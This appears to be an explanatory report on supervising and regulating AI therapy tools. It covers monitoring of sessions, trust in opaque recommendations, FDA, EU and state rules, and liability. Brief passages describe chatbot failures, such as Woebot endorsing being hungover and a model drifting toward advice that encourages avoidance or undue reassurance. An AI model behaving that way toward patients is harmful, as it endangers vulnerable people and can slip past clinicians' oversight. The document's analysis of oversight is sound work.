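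Limbic promises closer supervision in Unpacked, its US service for people with depression or anxiety who have Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The company says an AI voice agent holds scheduled CBT sessions by telephone between the patient's contacts with a clinician. It says clinicians review sessions, get safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take it over. They also follow an emergency procedure if a patient is at immediate risk. Limbic planned to start the service on 27 August 2026. Its announcement does not include the number of patients each clinician supervises, which largely determines how much a clinician can review.

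### How much reading is possible

If 100 patients each have two half-hour sessions a week, listening to every session would take 100 hours a week, or nearly three full-time clinicians. Reading transcripts would take 60 hours, assuming 150 spoken words a minute and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. That is only 40% less time than therapists would need to hold the sessions themselves. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that manual review of every interaction is unlikely to be practical on a large scale.

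A service could read a random sample of sessions, or only those that trigger an alert. Suppose 4 of the 200 weekly sessions contain a serious error, such as a missed hint of suicidal thoughts, and an alert system detects 80% of these sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Nobody has established such rates for the services described here, so the table only illustrates how the methods differ.

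| Method | Reading time per week | Serious errors found, on average | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 200 sessions | 60 hours | Up to 4 | Errors that a tired reader overlooks |
| Read 20 sessions at random | 6 hours | 0.4 | Rare errors |
| Read the 13 or so flagged sessions | 4 hours | 3.2 | Problems that the alerts were not designed to detect |

Alerts are the best use of time for emergencies, and only an alert can bring in a clinician while the patient is still on the line. But someone has to be available to respond, and false alarms, which made up nearly all the alerts in StayWell, can take up much of that person's time.

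Random sampling is much better at finding common faults. If a supplier's update makes the model too reassuring in a fifth of sessions, an alert for suicidal words will not detect the change, but someone who reads 20 randomly chosen sessions has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one example. A service should therefore read more sessions than usual after each update.

The supplier can also repeat a fixed set of test conversations after every update, though these catch only some problems. Woebot's developers tested the chatbot with up to 42 invented users before their trial, and it broke none of their rules. During the trial, they recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover.

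Some problems become visible only over several weeks. A model might agree each week that a patient with social anxiety can skip one more invitation, and each session could seem kind and sensible by itself. To notice the pattern, a clinician would need to read a full month of that patient's sessions, which takes about two and a half hours. The weekly sample could include some complete series like this.

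The service also needs to have clinicians read some unflagged sessions to find out how many serious errors the alerts miss. With the figures above, on average fewer than one of the 187 or so unflagged sessions each week contains a serious error. A clinician who read 20 of these sessions every week would find a missed error about once in 12 weeks, so a few weeks without finding one do not show that the alerts are working.

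## Must a clinician understand a recommendation to justify following it?

Monitoring can show that a program is usually right without showing why. The therapist discussed earlier has a patient who scored 17 on the PHQ-9 at the first session and still scores 17 at the fifth. Her software recommends less problem-solving and more work on his motivation. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether she could justify following this advice if the program has done well in tests but nobody can tell her why it chose motivation for this patient.

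### The case for relying on tests

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that doctors already often make decisions they cannot fully explain. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, quote a passage in which he calls opaque decisions commonplace in medicine because knowledge of what causes disease is so incomplete. For example, doctors have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century because trials show that it works, although researchers are still unsure how.

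A plausible explanation can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was wrong. London therefore argues that insisting on a model people can understand, when a less readable one is more accurate, puts patients at risk. He would still limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and he wants trials that compare it with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients.

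Some writers have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This preference matters because an accurate program is of no use if therapists ignore it.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make the argument from testing more precise and call their version computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff can check its reliability by comparing its output with known answers and experimental data, making sure its results don't depend on a quirk of the model, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts. Staff don't have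 to understand its calculations, though Durán and Jongsma accept that some insight into them can add to the evidence.

They also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors who all believe the prediction and put safety first would still act differently. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

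Similarly, the therapist may have good reason to believe that her patient would do better with work on motivation, and still have to decide whether to switch. She would need much stronger evidence to discharge him on the program's advice than to try two sessions on motivation, because after a discharge she might never learn that the advice was wrong.

### What the patient may ask

Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems became more accurate than any doctor, doctors would have a duty to follow them, other things being equal, much as a general practitioner should accept an expert's reading of a scan. This duty would clash with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information and reach a decision together. In their example, a program estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can't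 tell her. In another version, the program ranks surgical removal of both breasts above the treatment Mary prefers. Her doctor can discuss the side effects of each, but can't explain why the program gives her preferred treatment such a low chance of success.

A therapy patient who has done every exercise might ask why the software has picked motivation as the focus. If the therapist can't answer, the patient may go along with the change half-heartedly. This is a bigger problem in therapy than in surgery because the patient has to do much of the work himself.

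In reply to London's point about ordinary medicine, Bjerring and Busch argue that some specialist understands a blood test even if the doctor may not. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor usually knows who took part in the trials and how researchers measured the effect, and can use this to answer some of the patient's questions. A black box, by contrast, might base its advice on a combination of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would make no sense to anyone.

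This answer works better against untested software than against software tested in a good trial. After such a trial, the therapist can tell her patient who took part, what the researchers compared and how much difference the advice made, which is roughly what a doctor can say about lithium. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide part of the explainability that patients and doctors need to make their own decisions.

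A trial of a recommendation program still differs from a drug trial. Everyone in the treatment group of a lithium trial is offered lithium, but a program's recommendations vary between patients. Suppose the program recommends problem-solving for 80% of patients, which lowers their final PHQ-9 scores by 2 points, and motivation for the other 20%, which raises theirs by 1. Scores fall by 1.4 points on average and the trial succeeds, even though the motivation recommendation, which is the one this therapist received, does harm. She should therefore ask for results for each type of recommendation, although a trial may be too small to give them reliably.

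The patient may also want something the program does not predict. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to survive. Some patients would accept a shorter life with less suffering. McDougall fears that hidden value judgements, such as ranking by survival, could bring back paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best". She wants systems whose rankings change with the patient's goals.

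Durán and Jongsma reply that a patient's freedom to choose depends on whether the program lists several treatments with their risks or offers only one, not on whether anyone can read its formula. Bjerring and Busch also accept that doctor and patient can still discuss values once they have the program's advice. But that discussion only works if the therapist knows what the program is designed to improve. A prediction of PHQ-9 scores is little help to a patient whose main aim is to get back to work. PETRUSHKA's ranking of antidepressants already partly reflects patients' priorities.

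### How good is the therapist's own judgement?

The demand for reasons is less convincing because therapists cannot always supply good ones themselves. CBT and counselling have similar average results for depression, although their theories differ. Onah and Gwar note that outcomes depend on the therapeutic relationship and the therapist's competence as well as on specific techniques. When a patient recovers after six weeks of challenging his beliefs, neither he nor the therapist can be sure that this caused the recovery. Some therapists also choose strategies by personal inclination or familiarity, according to the 2023 article by Lutz and colleagues.

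In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical rules predict better when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois a point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. He was correct for about 86% of the men he classed as unlikely to break parole, while two prison psychiatrists were correct for about 85% and 80% of the men they classed that way. For men classed as likely to break parole, Burgess was correct for about 51%, and the psychiatrists for about 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess's method made a prediction for everyone.

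In mental health, statistical predictions are modestly more accurate than practitioners' predictions. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies comparing the two in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If this is a relative gain, a formula would be right about 68 times in 100 where a practitioner was right 60 times. Recht reports that statistics did better in 52% of the 48 comparisons, practitioners did better in 10%, and the rest were about equal. Grove, Zald and colleagues found an average advantage of about 10% across health and behaviour more widely in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. These figures would probably surprise many clinicians. London observes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own predictions and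 undervalue statistical ones.

Recht argues that the rules of this contest almost guarantee the result. If judges score predictions by average accuracy, and the future resembles the past, the best strategy is to use the rule with the best past average. Meehl knew that a clinician may notice something the rule leaves out. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90%. Meehl still wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they make such exceptions.

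A service could show its therapists how often they are right when they overrule a formula. Without such figures, they can't know whether overruling makes predictions more accurate. Suppose a formula predicts that none of 100 patients will improve, and it is right about 60 of them. A therapist overrules it for 20 patients because of things she knows about them. If 12 of the 20 improve, the combined predictions are right for 64 patients. If only 8 improve, they are right for 56. Overruling raises accuracy only if she is right in more than half of these cases.

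To recognise a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the program doesn't take into account, the therapist needs to know which facts the program already uses, but not how it combines them. She also needs practice in judging cases herself, and Recht warns that decision tools can erode clinicians' expertise.

The research since Meehl supports statistical prediction, but not necessarily black boxes. Anyone could work out Burgess's scores with a pencil. The comparisons of statistical and clinical prediction also cover questions such as whether a patient will improve, but leave out much of what a therapist decides at session five, such as what to say to him about his motivation. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for such open-ended questions.

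### Is software held to a higher standard?

Durán and Jongsma cite work by Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the idea that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect a therapist's reasoning either, and she may come up with her explanation for changing approach only afterwards. Patients and supervisors who accept this seem inconsistent if they reject a well-tested program for lacking an explanation.

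However, software differs from therapists in important ways. A therapist with a mistaken belief about motivation might affect 50 patients a year, while a program with the same fault could affect 50,000. The therapist's colleagues probably don't all share her belief, but a second opinion from another clinic that uses the program would repeat the mistake. A therapist can also respond to things nobody planned for. If a patient mentions that his mother has just died, she will reconsider at once, whereas a model with no information about bereavement will give the same advice as before.

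These differences are good reasons to test software more thoroughly than therapists and to monitor it more closely. They are weaker reasons to insist on an explanation, which would stop a fault from spreading only if someone recognised the fault. Extra testing is also reasonable to demand because software is much easier to test. A supplier can run a program on 10,000 past cases overnight, which no therapist could do.

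### The same advice from three systems

The advice to work on motivation could come from a locked model, a system that learns online or a language model. Even if the wording were identical, the reasons for trusting it would differ, because a trial provides evidence only for what it tested.

Suppose version 2.1 of a locked model was tested in a randomised trial of 600 adults with depression. Patients whose therapists received its advice finished 1.5 points lower on the PHQ-9, and the results were good for each type of recommendation. If a therapist's clinic uses version 2.1 and her patient resembles those in the trial, she has good grounds for following the model's recommendation. The grounds are weaker if the patient is 17, if his main problem is PTSD, or if the clinic has moved to version 3.

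A model's results can drop sharply on patients outside the data used to build it, though it is hard to say by how much. Lutz and colleagues compare several models that choose between therapies. Two models for PTSD had effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.47 when researchers tested them on the patients used to build them. A German model for patients with various diagnoses had an effect size of 0.09, which could be due to chance, on 413 patients kept out of training. Among the half of these patients with the strongest recommendations, the effect size was 0.33. These models made different choices for different patients, so the comparison is rough.

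The real evidence is also weaker than the imaginary trial's. At Trier, access to a system that recommends this kind of change had no detectable effect on the average patient. Anyone who thinks tested reliability is what matters should therefore be cautious about such advice for now, even if the model is easy to understand.

A trial of an online learner tests the learning procedure over a period, and the version in use today may not have existed during the trial. Suppose the system updates every week and patients in the trial gained 1.5 points on average. They may have gained 0.5 points in the first half of the trial and 2.5 in the second, or the reverse. If the gain shrank, the current version could be almost useless.

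Recent results would help, but there are few for any one version. If 25 patients a week receive the system's advice and half of them improve, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement rate runs from about 30% to 70%. A trial would need about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between improvement rates of 50% and 40%. Advising 385 patients would take more than 15 weeks, and the system would be updated every week during that time. Durán and Jongsma count a system's history as evidence that it is reliable, but each update makes that history a little less relevant. A service can slow this by limiting how far the system may change before someone tests it again.

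With a language model, it is not even clear which process the service should test. If the therapist enters the same notes 20 times, the model might recommend motivation 13 times, carrying on as before 5 times and something else twice. Researchers would have to decide whether to test the first answer or the most common one, and their results would apply only to the model version they tested, with the same hidden instructions and similar notes. The answers are also open-ended, so researchers cannot simply count the right ones the way Burgess did. If reliability were her only justification, the therapist would have the least evidence for following this kind of recommendation.

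A language model can, however, give the clinician a reason she can check, such as that the patient stopped doing his exercises in week three, just after he said that his wife considers therapy a waste of time. This may have had nothing to do with how the model arrived at its advice, but she can ask the patient whether it is true. If he says yes, her justification rests on his answer, regardless of where the idea came from. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions in which AI played a part.

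### What the clinical note could say

A colleague who reads the note later should be able to see how far the decision depended on the software. With the locked model from the imaginary trial, the therapist could write:

> His PHQ-9 score was 17 at sessions 1 and 5. The program (version 2.1) recommends less problem-solving and more work on motivation. In its trial, adults with depression did better on average when their therapists had its advice, which included advice of this type. It has no information about life events, so I asked him, and he reported none. Neither my supervisor nor I can see why it recommends work on motivation for him. I told him this and said we could also carry on as before. He would like to try the change. We will spend two sessions on it and go back to the earlier plan if neither of us sees any progress.

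The clinician's decision to follow advice she doesn't understand is defensible here because the evidence applies to both the model version and the patient, the change is small and easy to reverse, and the patient agreed to it knowing how little she could explain.

With the online learner, she should give the advice less weight and have a reason of her own:

> His PHQ-9 score was 17 at sessions 1 and 5. The program (Sunday's update) had a 55% chance of picking motivation and a 45% chance of picking problem-solving, and it picked motivation. The service's last monthly check found no drop in results. He knows the program varies its advice partly to learn, and that he can opt out. He has done one exercise in five weeks and says he can't see the point of them, so I would have suggested this change anyway. I saved the output because next week's version may give different advice. I will review this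 at session 7.

With the language model, the note should depend on what she found out when she checked:

> His PHQ-9 score was 17 at sessions 1 and 5. I asked the service's language model for ideas and saved the model version, my question and its answer. The model suggested working on motivation because his wife disapproves of therapy. He says that isn't the problem. He is afraid that if he gets better he will have to go back to a job he hates. We agreed to spend the next two sessions on that, and my supervisor supports the plan.

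## What do regulators require clinicians to be able to review?

In the US, a maker can sell some software that advises clinicians without asking the FDA, as long as clinicians get enough information to review the basis for each recommendation. Without that information, the software counts as a medical device, and the maker may need FDA authorisation before selling it.

### The test for exempt software

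Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
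4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Most therapy models would meet the first criterion because they use questionnaires. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the full document, exempt software may use a patient's average daily steps, but a program that analyses the sound of someone coughing or reciting sentences is a device. A program that analysed a patient's voice for signs of depression would therefore probably be a device too.

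The second criterion covers information whose relevance to care is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. PHQ-9 scores clearly qualify. The Karolinska model also uses how many milliseconds a patient takes to fill in a questionnaire, and a maker might find it hard to show that this is accepted medical information.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving clinicians the following in plain language:

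- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what patient information it needs, how to obtain it and why it matters
- how the developers built and tested the model, with whose data and with what results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

The FDA wants this information even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret. A maker may use another approach as long as clinicians can still review the basis for the software's advice.

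In one of the FDA's examples, a program fails this requirement. It ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The clinician has time to think and knows which patient information the program uses. But the program doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the treatments' labels, so the FDA considers it a device. A similar program for cancer drugs meets the requirement because it provides all of this information.

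The fourth criterion does not require a readable formula. The guidance mentions machine learning only as one of several methods a maker might summarise. However, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced its advice. A feature attribution could provide this information, but in the antidepressant experiment, a list of influential details did not help clinicians reject wrong advice. A maker could therefore meet the criterion with an explanation that doesn't help clinicians catch errors. The FDA notes only that some developers may need to test usability.

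If software is exempt, the FDA doesn't check its accuracy before clinicians use it. A clinic offered a model like the 2020 Sheffield one would have to notice for itself that the formulas predicted who improves only slightly better than guessing.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance effectively required exempt software to offer a list of options. The 2026 version allows a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington (2026), a law firm, points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law and has only decided not to enforce device rules in these cases, and the guidance supports this. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's commentary, concludes instead that such software can now fall outside the definition of a device. The difference matters to makers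 because the FDA could resume enforcement without a change in the law.

Covington also notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". NICE recommends several therapies for depression in England, so if its guidance were the standard, a program that recommended only CBT would not qualify. The maker could easily fix this by showing the predictions for each therapy, as the Trier Treatment Navigator does for its three strategies. The therapist would then also see how much better the recommended option was predicted to be than the others.

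The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. Cooley objects that the FDA still cites only one article on the bias, which an aerospace institute published in 2004. Newer experiments provide better evidence that the bias exists, but the pathology study described earlier did not find that it was more common under time pressure.

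The table applies the test to some of the systems described so far. The results are inferences from the FDA's examples, not decisions by the agency.

| Software | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CBT and counselling for a therapist and supplies the recommended information | Exempt | The therapist can review the options |
| Warns a therapist before the next session that scores are flat, and shows the comparison patients | Exempt | The therapist has time to check |
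| Alerts a clinician that a patient may be about to attempt suicide | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Sets the length of each week's therapy call | Device | It directs treatment instead of advising on it |
| Treats a patient's depression through conversation | Device | Its user is a patient |

The guidance doesn't seem to class every treatment selection model as a device. One of its examples of potentially exempt software identifies which class of allergy drug is likely to be most effective for a patient. Cooley's examples of devices, however, include software that predicts a patient's response to treatment, which would cover every treatment selection model.

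A chatbot for patients fails the third criterion, so better explanations can't make it exempt. Its maker might avoid device regulation by selling it for general wellbeing, because the FDA has a lighter policy for low-risk wellness products. The same conversation about sleep and worry could therefore come from a regulated treatment for anxiety or an unregulated app for everyday stress.

### Approving changes before they happen

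Device makers usually need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get approval for specified future changes when the FDA first reviews the device. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

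These plans suit a locked model that developers retrain periodically. A maker might commit to retraining once a year, testing each new version on data from 1,000 patients not used in training, and releasing it only if its predictions are at least as accurate as the previous version's. The plan should also explain how the maker will account for patients whose treatment the old version influenced.

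Online learning is harder to cover in a plan because nobody can run a clinical test after every update. A plan could instead fix the learning procedure and set limits. For example, it could require the reward to stay the same, every option's probability to stay between 20% and 80%, and the system to return to an approved version if it breaks a rule. The FDA would then be approving a range of possible versions, including some that nobody has tested on patients. Software can enforce the limits automatically, but it takes many weeks of results to find out whether patients still benefit.

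The maker of a chatbot may not control changes to the language model behind it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how makers should detect and evaluate updates to another company's model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) suggests rerunning a set of tests every night. For therapy conversations, the maker would have to repeat each test many times to tell the effects of an update from chance variation.

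### Therapy by language model

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical language model that doctors would prescribe as therapy for adults with depression, and how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription or if children used it. The committee only advises the FDA, so the meeting did not change the rules.

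Under the FDA's TEMPO pilot, selected makers can offer digital health devices before the FDA has authorised them for that use. Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026) explains that makers must collect data during treatment, share them with the FDA and later apply for authorisation. The agency plans to select up to ten makers in each of four areas, including behavioural health, which includes depression and anxiety. It announced the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, in July 2026. Limbic joined in August with Unpacked, its supervised telephone service.

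Makers can also ask the FDA not to enforce some of its rules on research. Mondaq's *CMS And FDA Unveil A Digital Health Pilot For Chronic Conditions* lists two sets, which cover informed consent and review by an ethics board. Clinicians still need patients' consent to treatment. They should tell patients that the FDA has not authorised the device for this use and that their results will help the agency decide whether to authorise that use.

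TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays organisations according to how many of their patients reach health targets, which gives them a reason to care about results. The data should help the FDA find safety problems, but may be less useful for judging whether the treatment works. Many patients may improve anyway, as in StayWell, so the FDA will need a suitable comparison group.

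In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from providing information, through directing someone to act, to taking action under supervision or alone. By this approach, a program that explains avoidance to a patient would rank below one that chooses exposure exercises. A program that decides whether a suicidal patient needs emergency help would rank near the top even if it only gives advice.

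The risk of a chatbot conversation is hard to grade because the conversation can change. A chatbot may begin by explaining how anxiety works and, 20 messages later, advise the patient to stop seeing a friend. The FDA is considering whether to judge risk over a realistic course of conversation, and whether software for patients is riskier because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. Innolitics treats it as settled that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the FDA is still considering this, which is the safer reading because the FDA's paper sets no policy.

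The FDA suggests a testing approach based on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run many test cases to check skills such as recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use and communicating clearly. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example with actors playing patients, with the software running unseen alongside normal care, or in a clinical trial. The test would cover the complete product, not just the language model inside it, which is sensible because Limbic's added programs changed how clinicians rated the same models.

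The FDA suggests that some devices may not need a prospective clinical study. For a product that treats depression, however, a randomised trial would be much better evidence than high ratings for its conversations.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitor their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, supports this approach. It argues that a trial before release tests only one version of a product, that the cost of a trial can bankrupt a small company, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. These are good arguments for monitoring, but not for replacing a comparison group with it. Monitoring can catch a model that starts encouraging avoidance, but may not show that patients would have recovered just as quickly without the model.

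The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 submissions with varied advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports grading risk in two ways but wants the FDA to refine the method. The FDA has not yet issued guidance. The head of its digital health centre has said formal guidance is the goal, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but Covington expects it could take months or years. The guidance may also require new laws, since the FDA has not settled whether its existing powers are sufficient.

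### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent exemption for software that clinicians can review. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess that device. EU device rules generally require this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A machine learning model that ranks therapies would therefore usually be high-risk, even if US rules could exempt it because therapists can review its advice. A chatbot that treats depression would usually be high-risk too, but a mood diary for general wellbeing might not be a medical device.

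The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately. One of these uses is deciding, for a public authority, whether someone is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A program that decided who may have publicly funded therapy could count as such a use, but one that helps a therapist choose between CBT and counselling probably would not. The 2028 date could still change in practice, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 that the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

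Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and overrule or stop it. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, any features that help to explain its output and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

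The organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a therapist may understand a recommendation but be unable to change it. In the plan for the veterans' pain trial, the system's choice largely fixed the length of each call. A European service with the same rule would have to show that its therapists could intervene in practice.

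The Act allows for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the maker specifies in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. An American change control plan works in a similar way. The maker must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. This could apply to a model that retrains on patients who improved because of its own alerts.

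Patients have only a limited right to an explanation. The Act lets people ask for a clear account of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements, but only for the separately listed uses. A patient whose therapist follows the software's ordinary treatment recommendation would not have this right, even though the software is high-risk. EU data protection law gives further rights over significant decisions that are fully automated, so it may help if software assigns treatment without a clinician's involvement.

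### Two American states

Illinois has much stricter rules. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, a licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may produce recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

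A therapist in Illinois could therefore use a program that ranks CBT and counselling, as long as she makes the decision, but she could not let a chatbot conduct sessions, even if she read every transcript the next day. A supervised telephone service such as Unpacked would seem to break the same rule. Joining TEMPO would not exempt it, because the FDA can decide only how to enforce its own requirements.

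The law also bans professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. This ban might cover Limbic's classifiers, which detect clinically relevant states in conversations. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that predicts a PHQ-9 score, since the score describes a mental state but the patient supplies the answers. The law protects patients from untested AI therapists, but it would also keep out well-tested ones, so some patients in Illinois may wait longer for treatment.

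Utah is less strict. It has an office that can relax some state rules for companies testing AI products, and in 2026 the state began a pilot of automated renewals for psychiatric prescriptions. The pilot covers drugs, not therapy, but it shows how far a state may go in letting software act before a clinician reviews the decision.

Renewing a prescription is a treatment decision, even though a clinician has already chosen the drug. Suppose a patient has taken an antidepressant for six months without side effects, and his PHQ-9 score is still 17. A program that checks only whether the drug is safe would renew it, while a clinician might ask whether it is working. Automated renewal therefore needs something like an off-track alert that sends such patients to a person.

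### Who answers for harm?

Suppose the therapist from the earlier example follows the software's advice to work on motivation, and her patient gets much worse. He could try to hold her, the clinic or the software's maker responsible. Which claim succeeds would depend on the country, on the facts and often on questions that no court has decided.

A claim against a therapist would normally depend on whether she acted as a reasonably competent professional would have. Following the software would not excuse her if she had ignored obvious signs that the advice was wrong. Her clinical note would help her defence if it showed that she had checked the advice with the patient and set a date to review it. Courts have not settled how much a therapist must understand about a model before she relies on it. If using such software becomes normal practice, a patient might also argue that ignoring a correct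 warning was negligent.

The clinic may be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, which a therapist may have had no control over. For example, it might have bought a model that nobody had tested on patients like the one who was harmed, failed to train its staff, or given each therapist too many alerts to check.

The software's maker could face a claim that the product was defective or came with inadequate warnings, but US courts have not consistently treated software as a product in such claims. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after a teenager's suicide. The parties settled before trial, so the case did not establish who is liable when such a chatbot causes harm. The chatbot was also not a clinical treatment.

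The US Supreme Court has ruled that FDA approval blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the most demanding type of review. Products that clinics use under TEMPO have not been through that review, so their makers shouldn't expect the same protection.

The EU's new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and in some cases to presume a defect when the injured person would find it excessively difficult to obtain the technical evidence. It is unknown how courts will apply this to a patient whose depression got worse during therapy. Many patients get worse even when no one has made a mistake, so proving that the software caused the harm could be harder than proving that it was faulty.

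The FDA's discussion paper suggests comparing some AI devices with an average clinician, but Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this would fit with legal accountability for harm. A product that performs as well as the average therapist in tests may still give one patient advice that no competent therapist would give.

Limbic's head of clinical operations says that a clinician remains responsible for every Unpacked patient. Patients therefore know whom to turn to, but a court could still hold the company liable too. If a clinician with 200 patients had time to read only a few of their sessions and missed a dangerous reply, a court would have to decide whether she should have found it or whether Limbic should have given her fewer patients.
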